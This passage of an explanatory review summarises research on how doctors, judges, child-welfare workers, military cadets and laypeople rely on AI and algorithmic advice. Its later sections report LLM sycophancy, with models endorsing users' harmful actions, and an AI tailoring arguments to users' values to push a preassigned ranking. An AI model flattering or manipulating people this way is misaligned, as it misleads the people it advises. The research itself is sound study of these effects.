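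Newer models also score well above unaided doctors on treatment decisions. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models, scored 86.6 out of 100 on plans for initial treatment, while physicians scored 61.2. On plans for further tests and examinations, Opus scored 90.3 and physicians scored 66.9.

These results don't settle whether doctors should leave the diagnosis to AI, because a written case contains the relevant facts, already sorted, and usually leads to one diagnosis. In a clinic, someone first has to get the facts from a patient who may be frightened or forgetful. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to those conditions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with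 simulated patients, and in some of them an AI assistant listened and displayed suggestions. It had only the information the doctor had drawn out. The doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The gain for the single most likely diagnosis was smaller and could be due to chance. The company that makes the assistant was involved in the study, and the doctors without it could not look anything up.

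### The mistakes that advice corrected

Much of the benefit came from diagnoses that doctors had left off their lists. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis in 178 cases where the doctor's first list had omitted it, and doctors accepted the correction in 85 of them. This help matters most for rare diseases, which a doctor may see once in a career. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared doctors, from residents to senior specialists, with PULSE, an LLM system that searches the scientific literature. The doctors were less accurate on rarer diseases, but PULSE was not. Doctors who worked with PULSE corrected some of their first errors and considered a wider range of diagnoses.

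AI advice can also keep doctors from overtreating patients. *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024) reports an experiment in which prospective doctors made treatment decisions under different payment schemes. AI advice reduced overtreatment by up to 62%, with the largest reduction under the scheme that best aligned the doctor's interests with the patient's. The researchers estimated that money accounted for 57% of the incentive to overtreat and other motives for 43%, and they expect AI to help with the other motives. That makes sense if some doctors overtreat because they are unsure, since good advice can reassure them. Advice will do less to stop a doctor who knows the treatment is unnecessary and earns a fee for it.

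Doctors in the kidney trial missed far more right answers by relying too little on GPT-5 than by relying on it too much. They kept a wrong answer in 93 of the 178 cases where GPT-5 could have corrected it, while only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 apparently include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so that figure isn't a clean measure of how well doctors resist bad advice.

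### Wrong advice, planted on purpose

Real AI errors are too scattered to study easily, so Qazi and colleagues used deliberate ones in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult a diagnostic recommendation from GPT-4o for each case, use conventional references or do neither. The researchers offered half of the doctors GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations and the other half a set with errors inserted into three of the six.

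Three graders who did not know each doctor's group marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Doctors offered the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those offered the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the doctor's first-choice diagnosis, the figures were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

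The average loss probably understates how much a wrong recommendation affects a doctor who reads it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the wrong advice can have had little or no effect on the rest. Three of the six recommendations were also sound in both groups. If the two groups did equally well on those, the entire loss came from the other three cases and averaged about 28 points on them. The trial can't show how much harm GPT-4o does in ordinary use, because that depends on how often it is wrong and whether its own errors are as convincing as the planted ones.

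Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the loss may be the ordinary effect of wrong information rather than a bias towards machines. A doctor might do just as badly after reading the same false statement in a textbook or hearing it from a respected colleague. The trial can't rule this out, because the planted errors always came from ChatGPT.

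To separate the two explanations, researchers would need another arm in which doctors get the same flawed recommendations, word for word, but believe that an experienced colleague wrote them. A further arm should get the sound recommendations under the colleague's name, in case doctors generally follow colleagues' advice more or less than AI's. Suppose that errors lower doctors' scores by 14 points under ChatGPT's name. If the drop is also 14 points under the colleague's name, doctors are no more susceptible to errors from AI than to errors from a colleague. If it is only 5, the other 9 points are automation bias. A larger drop under the colleague's name would mean that doctors are warier of AI. Practising doctors will take part in experiments that compare sources of advice. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) studied how 372 Danish primary care doctors weigh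 diagnostic signals from AI against those from established tools, holding accuracy constant.

The trial also had no group without advice, so the 14 points combine the effect of missing three good recommendations with the effect of reading three bad ones. If a doctor would have scored poorly on a case without any advice, the low score reflects the lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

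In the simulated consultations in Spain, the AI assistant ran in the background even when the doctor couldn't see it, so Cusacovich and colleagues could count how often doctors reached the AI's wrong diagnosis by themselves. Doctors reached it 38.8% of the time when the suggestion was hidden and 55.8% when it was visible. The difference of 17 percentage points is a better estimate of the AI's influence than the 55.8%, though with so few doctors it could be due to chance.

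An earlier experiment also tested clinicians without AI, a baseline that Qazi and colleagues lacked. As McKnight's Senior Living reported, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. At those rates, it would take the gain from about four cases with the standard model to offset the loss from one with the biased model. Adding explanations to the biased predictions recovered only about two points, which could be due to chance. Wrong advice can therefore make clinicians less accurate than they would be with no advice.

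### Who resists wrong advice, and when

Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong AI advice, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These comparisons again lack a group without advice, so they overstate how many mistakes the wrong suggestions caused. But that alone does not easily explain why experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, since both groups did about equally well when it was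 right.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, who received an AI's plain-language explanations of its views on skin conditions. Persuasive explanations made laypeople trust the AI whether or not it was right. The effect was much smaller among people with more clinical training, but it did not disappear.

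The dermatology doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study were more selective than the term "automation bias" suggests. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 64.3% of cases. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases. In total they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. They scrutinised CORA's citations, so their behaviour was far from what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, which is adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. But the citations sometimes misled them. When CORA was wrong and the doctor thought that at least one source supported it, the doctor gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support it.

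So checking the evidence, as a careful doctor should, protected them only when the evidence looked weak. But the researchers didn't assign the citations at random. Doctors who were already unsure may have been quicker both to find a source convincing and to switch, which would exaggerate the citation's effect.

Better AI may not solve the problem. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns of automation complacency, in which people monitor a highly reliable system poorly because it seldom fails. A more accurate system makes fewer errors, but doctors may catch a smaller share of them. Training didn't protect the Pakistani doctors either. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of one possible remedy.

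### When results contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors who treat many patients eventually notice that an AI is wrong about those patients. In two online experiments, 223 doctors each saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one after another. Half the patients carried an AI's label of high sensitivity to a new drug and half carried a label of low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

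In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, the drug worked equally well for all patients: 70% recovered with it and 20% without it. The doctors gave it to 89% of the "high-sensitivity" patients but only 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the doctors' average was 69.5 for the "high-sensitivity" patients and 51 for the others.

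In the second experiment, with 118 other doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors gave it to 78% of the "high-sensitivity" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both.

The doctors' decisions helped hide the AI's mistake. In the first experiment, the treatment rates imply that about 65% of the "high-sensitivity" patients recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. The second group did worse because doctors had withheld a working drug from so many of them. A doctor who remembered only each group's overall recovery rate would have thought the AI was right. To find the error, the doctor had to compare treated patients across the two groups. In the second experiment, the doctors saw many treated patients recover. To discover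 that the drug was useless, they had to notice that untreated patients recovered just as often.

This probably wasn't specific to AI advice. In the first experiment, the doctors' attitudes to AI and their ratings of its reliability did not predict how often they gave the drug or how much they followed the labels. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public in an earlier study, which did not explicitly say that the classification came from an AI. That fits Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's explanation, but it isn't a clean test, because no group of doctors got the same labels from a human expert.

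The task was also much simpler than medical practice. The doctors had no patient histories, and the researchers did not tell them whether anyone had validated the AI. Believing the labels was reasonable at the start, but the doctors changed their minds worryingly little after 60 results, even though these came immediately and without any of the confusion of a real clinic.

### What this does to the patient's consent

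A patient who consents on a doctor's advice relies on the doctor to have caught the AI's mistakes. On average, the patient probably benefits from the AI. If each of the 736 decisions in the dermatology study had concerned a real patient, the doctor would have switched from a wrong answer to a right one for about 15 in every 100 patients, who could then have accepted or refused treatment with a more accurate understanding of their condition. But for about 3 in every 100, the doctor would have given up a right answer for a wrong one, and the patient would have consented on the basis of that error. These patients could not have known from the conversation that this had happened.

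Asking questions, the usual protection for a patient with doubts, may not help much. Suppose a woman asks her doctor whether a drug really works, and the doctor is in the same position as the participants in Vinas and colleagues' second experiment. The doctor can honestly reply that most patients who took it got better, but this gives her a false idea of what she is agreeing to. If she asks for evidence, the doctor may show her a citation that seems to support the AI's mistake.

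If an AI wrongly labels a patient a poor responder to a treatment, the patient may never hear of it and so cannot decide whether to have it. The same can happen when the right choice depends on the patient's values. Goh and colleagues give the example of a two-centimetre lump found by chance in a patient's lung. Depending on the patient's wishes and circumstances, the sensible next step could be an immediate biopsy, a scan or repeated imaging. If an AI wrongly classifies the lump as harmless and the doctor accepts this, the doctor may offer only repeated imaging, and a patient who would have wanted the biopsy will agree to wait.

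## How do judges, caseworkers and officers use AI recommendations about other people?

Unlike patients, who can turn down a treatment that both the doctor and the AI recommend, defendants can't turn down a bail decision and parents can't decline an investigation into suspected neglect. If the AI is wrong, the defendant or the child suffers the consequences, and the official who relied on it may never find out. AI recommendations usually shift judges' and caseworkers' decisions a little, but these officials often overrule them.

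### How a risk score reaches a judge

Most of the evidence comes from US courts, where judges often see a score for a defendant's risk of missing a court date or committing a crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that most of these tools are older statistical formulas and machine learning is rare.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a risk assessment called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) worked in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, court staff looked up the person's record and calculated the PSA from age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It scored the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime from 1 to 6 each, and gave a yes-or-no warning for violent crime. A second formula combined these results with local policy to recommend either a signature bond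 (release on a signed promise to return) or cash bail (release only after depositing money).

The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. The judge could accept, change or ignore the recommendation, and also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family and time in the area, which the PSA did not include.

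### What the PSA changed

To test the PSA, staff gave the judge the printout only when the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so this worked much like a coin toss. The experiment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 early cases, about 40% of the total. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the printout and 69.9% without it. A court that counted every match as the judge following the PSA would therefore have greatly overestimated its influence. When the decision and the recommendation differed, the recommendation was usually harsher.

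The final results also show a modest shift towards the recommendations (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). Among people who scored 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the PSA, compared with 58% when the judge didn't. Cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. But the rate of new crime was 28% with the PSA and 27% without it, and the researchers found no clear change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness.

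Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The scores didn't separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County. Bail itself may also have made little difference, since they estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave after one bail decision but not after another. If that is right, even perfect predictions could not have reduced crime much through bail.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

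To find out whether a bail decision was right, researchers need to know what the person would have done with a signature bond. They can't observe that if the judge demanded cash bail. Someone who stayed in jail and committed no crime may have been harmless, or may only have lacked the opportunity. Researchers can't assume that people given cash bail resemble those given signature bonds, because the judge may have treated them differently for reasons missing from the data. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

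Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose the judge decides 100 randomly assigned cases without the PSA and 100 with it, and gives 75 signature bonds in each group. Without the PSA, 55 of the 75 people behave well. With it, 57 do. Because the cases were assigned at random, each group should contain about the same number of people, N, who would behave well on a signature bond. The judge demanded cash from N − 55 of them without the PSA and from N − 57 with it. The PSA therefore prevented two unnecessary demands for cash, whatever N is. The opposite mistake, a signature bond for someone who then misbehaves, can be counted directly in both groups.

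When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this reasoning to the real cases, they found no clear change in either kind of mistake.

They also compared the judge with the PSA alone, which is harder because the PSA never made the final decision. When the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash, what would have happened under a signature bond is unknown. The researchers could therefore calculate only the highest and lowest error rates that fit the data, but this range was enough to show that following the PSA alone would have meant demanding cash unnecessarily more often than the judge did.

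Whether the judge alone or the PSA alone did better overall depends on how bad each mistake is. For violent crime, the judge alone did better if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 0.35 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who goes on to commit a violent crime. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below these thresholds, it was unclear from the data which did better.

The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source LLM, and its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions. This is weak evidence about current LLMs, which are far more capable and could read the whole case file.

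In all these comparisons, cash bail counts as the right decision for anyone who would have misbehaved on a signature bond. If cash bail rarely prevents misconduct, many of the decisions counted as right did no good.

### When judges overrule the score

Judges look much worse in other studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one by Kleinberg and colleagues, who had no record of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Because courts had assigned cases at random to stricter and more lenient judges, the people released by lenient judges gave some idea of how those detained by strict judges would have behaved. In simulations, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. The judges had released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk.

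These gains depend on the assumption that judges are trying to do what the algorithm does, only less accurately. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found reason to doubt this in Virginia, where courts began using risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s. People convicted of nonviolent felonies who scored below a cutoff were recommended for an alternative to jail or prison. The scores influenced judges, since people just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion, the overall incarceration rate didn't change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

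Age explains part of this. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. A judge who ignores the score because they think a nineteen-year-old deserves less blame hasn't made a prediction error. The tool increased young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed it. The published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), estimates that always following the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

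Many overrides have no such justification. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted very little.

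Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence doesn't suggest judges over-rely on them. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second needs more care, because judges who often overrule a score may still follow it in cases where they should overrule it. The review doesn't cover judges who use chatbots.

### Caseworkers and a faulty score

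The best evidence that officials can spot an AI's mistakes comes from a software fault. Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, based on a child's predicted risk of being removed from home or reported again. If the removal score was 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

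The county later discovered that the software had been misreading some of its records, so some of the scores workers had seen were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

Workers paid attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have reached the supervisor threshold, and afterwards they investigated 71% of those that did. The share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, so the tool changed which families they investigated rather than how many.

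But they didn't follow the wrong scores blindly. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations in the first group led to services for the family, compared with 15% in the second. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the software put over the supervisor threshold and 57% of those it put there by mistake.

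This is evidence against the idea that people defer to a machine simply because it is a machine. The workers had heard the call and could open the original records, which the fault had not affected. They had also learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that newer staff might do worse. They also think that explaining each score could have exposed the fault or persuaded workers that they needn't check the records.

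The study is limited because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and even the right ones were only predictions. Some recalculated scores also differed from the originals because the records had changed since the call. An experiment would give a clearer answer, but deliberately showing wrong scores in real cases of suspected child abuse would be unethical.

### Identifying aircraft

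Military officers can make fatal mistakes by trusting automated systems too much or too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile systems contributed to three deaths, partly because of identification failures and a practice of favouring automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

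Horowitz and Kahn tested how people treat such advice by surveying 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then got a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether its source was well tested or still in testing.

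People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after the AI made a suggestion, compared with 25% of the time for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. That is plausible, but the figures don't measure over-reliance, because they count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants had identified only 53% of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, so it was reasonable for them to accept help.

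In May 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were also aged about 18 to 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong suggestion an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The amount of testing made little difference to how often the public changed their answers.

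Kahn and colleagues tentatively credit the cadets' military education and training in AI. Their own analysis gives little support to AI training as an explanation, because participants' background in AI did not predict whether they would follow wrong suggestions. The cadets may also differ from the public in ways unrelated to training, and they took part three years later, after ChatGPT had become famous. None of the participants was an officer in combat.

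### Time, feedback, blame and private information

| Setting | Time to decide | When the decider could learn the outcome | Who answers for a mistake | Information the AI lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail hearing | Minutes | Mainly after a release | The judge, sometimes at an election | Police account, lawyers' statements |
| Child-welfare hotline | Enough to check records | Mainly after an investigation | The worker, and in some cases a supervisor | What the caller said |
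| Aircraft experiment | 7 or 10 seconds | Practice rounds only | Nobody | None |

Time pressure probably makes people rely on AI more. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but these rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so following the advice made more sense. In its war against Iran, the US military used an AI system called Maven to give commanders information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days. Commanders could use the extra time to check a target, or they could just approve more targets.

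Judges get slow, one-sided feedback. If they release someone who commits a crime, they may well hear about it, but if they jail someone harmless, nothing reveals the mistake. They therefore can't easily learn from experience when a recommendation to detain someone is wrong. Even complete feedback may not be enough, since the doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments saw every patient's result and still believed meaningless labels.

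A recommendation can also change who gets the blame. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that bail judges not demand money from low- and moderate-risk defendants. The judges already had the risk predictions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for people just below the high-risk threshold, probably because a judge who follows an official recommendation takes less of the blame if the defendant commits another crime. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than jailing someone who wouldn't have reoffended.

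Public scrutiny, however, can make officials follow AI recommendations more often without making them better at telling when the recommendations are right. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

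Private information seems to be the best protection against a wrong score, if the official can tell which facts matter. It helped the hotline workers and the best bail judges, but an out-of-state address misled the other judges. The person the decision is about often has the most useful information. In Dane County the defence lawyer also received the PSA printout and could dispute it at the hearing. In Allegheny County the hotline worker decided whether to investigate before a social worker visited the family, so parents had little chance to correct a wrong score before the investigation began.

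## How does AI advice change the thinking that comes before a choice?

Someone making a careful choice notices what they don't know, gathers reasons, weighs them and judges how sure to be. Ideally, they also know afterwards what influenced their choice. AI advice can help or harm at each stage. Most experiments on this use puzzles, film trivia, imagined quarrels or investment exercises, with little or no money at stake. They are better evidence of how people use a readily available answer than of how Frank would decide about his knee.

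### Noticing that one does not know

A man who is unsure whether two of his medicines are safe together can ask a pharmacist, but he may not think he needs to if a chatbot has already given him a fluent answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 3,132 people. Participants got six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an LLM. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the LLM's answers were almost always wrong.

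| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Questions left unanswered without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the fourth experiment the AI's answer appeared whether or not anyone asked for it, and the result was similar. Without payment, people with the AI got 9.2% of the answers right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The AI must therefore have led some people to drop answers they would otherwise have got right, as well as tempting people to guess.

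Participants who were paid for accuracy earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so answering was worthwhile only when they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, which reminded people of these terms before every question, payment reduced how often they consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 times out of six. They also got 16% of the answers right instead of 11%, and said "I don't know" somewhat more often. But they still answered far too often. At these rates, the average person with the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and the average person without it about 3 cents.

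Participants probably felt that the AI had settled the question, much as if they had looked the answer up. That would be sensible with a reliable source, and fewer "I don't know" answers would be an improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test the effect of an AI that was usually right, though some newer models they tried were often right about all but the hardest question. It is worrying that people seem to rely on the AI to signal when an answer is doubtful, because LLMs often don't. A patient who thinks a chatbot has answered her question may not ask the surgeon, who would have given her a better answer.

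### Gathering reasons

A chatbot can give people more to think about than another person would. In the chat logs analysed in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, LLM advisers shared more facts than human advisers and justified their recommendations more often. Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research by So, Lo and Ross in which conversations with a purpose-built chatbot reduced people's mistaken beliefs about money, and the effect lasted.

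But the reasons may all favour the person asking. LLMs are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of messages:

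- On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human replies endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, such as faking a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action in 47% of cases.

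The paper's headline figure, that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it is best read as percentage points. The rates cover only replies that clearly took a side, which for the ordinary requests were typically fewer than a third of a model's replies. The human rate on the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers had chosen posts that the forum condemned. These limits don't account for the result for harmful actions, but they do mean that a user asking for everyday advice will often get a reply that neither endorses nor criticises what they did. The models tested are also no longer the newest.

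In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A woman who asks a chatbot about an argument with her brother may get several good reasons for her side and none for his. Even if she weighs those reasons carefully, she can still reach an unfair conclusion.

### Weighing the reasons

An AI can change how much weight people give each fact, even when the facts stay the same. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people were asked to rank three anonymised drug-company stocks as long-term investments. Each stock came with a case for and a case against, and no ranking was clearly best. Participants then discussed the stocks with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and ranked them again.

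For half of the participants, the AI adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their values and demographic details, without changing the evidence or the recommendation. In this group, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the other participants, and the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking were about twice as high. Adapting the AI's speaking style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

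Good human advisers also relate the facts to what a client cares about, so tailoring advice isn't necessarily a problem. But in this experiment, the researchers assigned the AI's ranking in advance, without regard to the participant's views. The AI then used the participant's values to argue for that ranking, which would have been the best one for them only by luck. An AI that first worked out which ranking suited the participant might have been just as persuasive, and the participant would have had trouble telling which kind of AI was advising them.

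### Adopting an answer without weighing it

People can also skip weighing the choice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this in three experiments with 1,372 people, giving each person seven puzzles that had tempting wrong answers. In an invented puzzle of the same kind, a kettle and a mug cost £44 together, and the kettle costs £40 more than the mug. The mug costs £2, but many people will think it costs £4, which would make the kettle £44 and the pair £48.

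In the first experiment, some people worked alone and others could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It always included a short explanation. The third experiment added a payment for each right answer and immediate feedback for some participants. The table shows how many puzzles people solved.

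| Experiment | Without AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, the AI raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong. People opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and the AI was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8% of the time in the first experiment and 73.2% across all three. Shaw and Nave count these cases as cognitive surrender.

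Those percentages overstate the AI's influence, partly because they leave out the puzzles for which people never opened the chat. Counting those, people in the first experiment took a wrong answer from the AI on about 42% of the puzzles where it would have given one. Many would have given the same wrong answer without the AI, since people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. If the AI made no difference when people didn't open the chat, the 14-point loss in accuracy over all puzzles becomes a loss of about 27 points on the puzzles for which they did. On that estimate, the AI caused only about a third of the errors that count as surrender.

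The experiments also recorded only people's answers, so someone who worked through the AI's explanation and found it convincing counts as surrendering, just like someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation. Both may be common. People who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its wrong answers, while people who did better on a short reasoning test resisted them more often, which suggests that at least some participants were checking the AI's answers.

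In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The deadline reduced accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under time pressure, people who used the AI at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when its advice was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. They didn't open the chat more often when they were rushed. Time pressure seems to have harmed them mainly by making it harder to find the right answer for themselves. Across the three experiments, people who got wrong advice rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, but only 6.2% of the time under the deadline.

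Payment and feedback made people more selective. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, up from 20.0%, and still accepted 92.2% of the right advice. The experiment can't show which of the two helped, because the same people received both. People also became much better at the puzzles without AI, so they still scored about 19 points lower with wrong advice than when working alone. The gap was about 12 points in the group without payment or feedback.

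The incentives in these experiments, twenty cents and a lottery ticket, were much smaller than the stakes of surgery. A patient has more reason to check an answer, and often has days to do it. But she may also be frightened or in pain, and if she is wrong, nobody will tell her within seconds. The puzzles also have short proofs that anyone can follow, whereas a patient usually can't verify a claim about her prognosis by thinking harder. We therefore can't infer from the experiments how often patients would surrender in this sense, or even whether they would do so more or less often than the participants did.

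### Is it a mistake to take the AI's word?

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their results support this. Nobody told participants that the AI was set up to be wrong about half the time, and most people would expect ChatGPT to get a simple sum right. Even with that error rate, accepting every answer would have been reasonable, because a participant who did so would have solved about 50% of the puzzles, compared with the 45.8% that people solved alone. With the AI available, participants averaged about 51%.

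People also learn most of what they know by taking someone's word for it. Frank has never checked the infection rate his surgeon quoted, and it would be odd to say he had failed to reason. If a chatbot is right about such figures more often than he would be, he does well to believe it unless he has reason to doubt it. People trust most advisers less than this, and participants in the weight-of-advice studies would often have done better to move further towards the advice.

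Relying on AI advice is hardest to defend when the advice is easy to check. Anyone can test an answer to the kettle puzzle in a few seconds, and someone with money at stake should. It is also harder to defend accepting wrong answers after feedback has shown that the AI makes mistakes. In the group with payment and feedback, people solved 64.2% of the puzzles without AI, so accepting every answer from an AI that was right half the time would have been a bad policy. They didn't accept every answer, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

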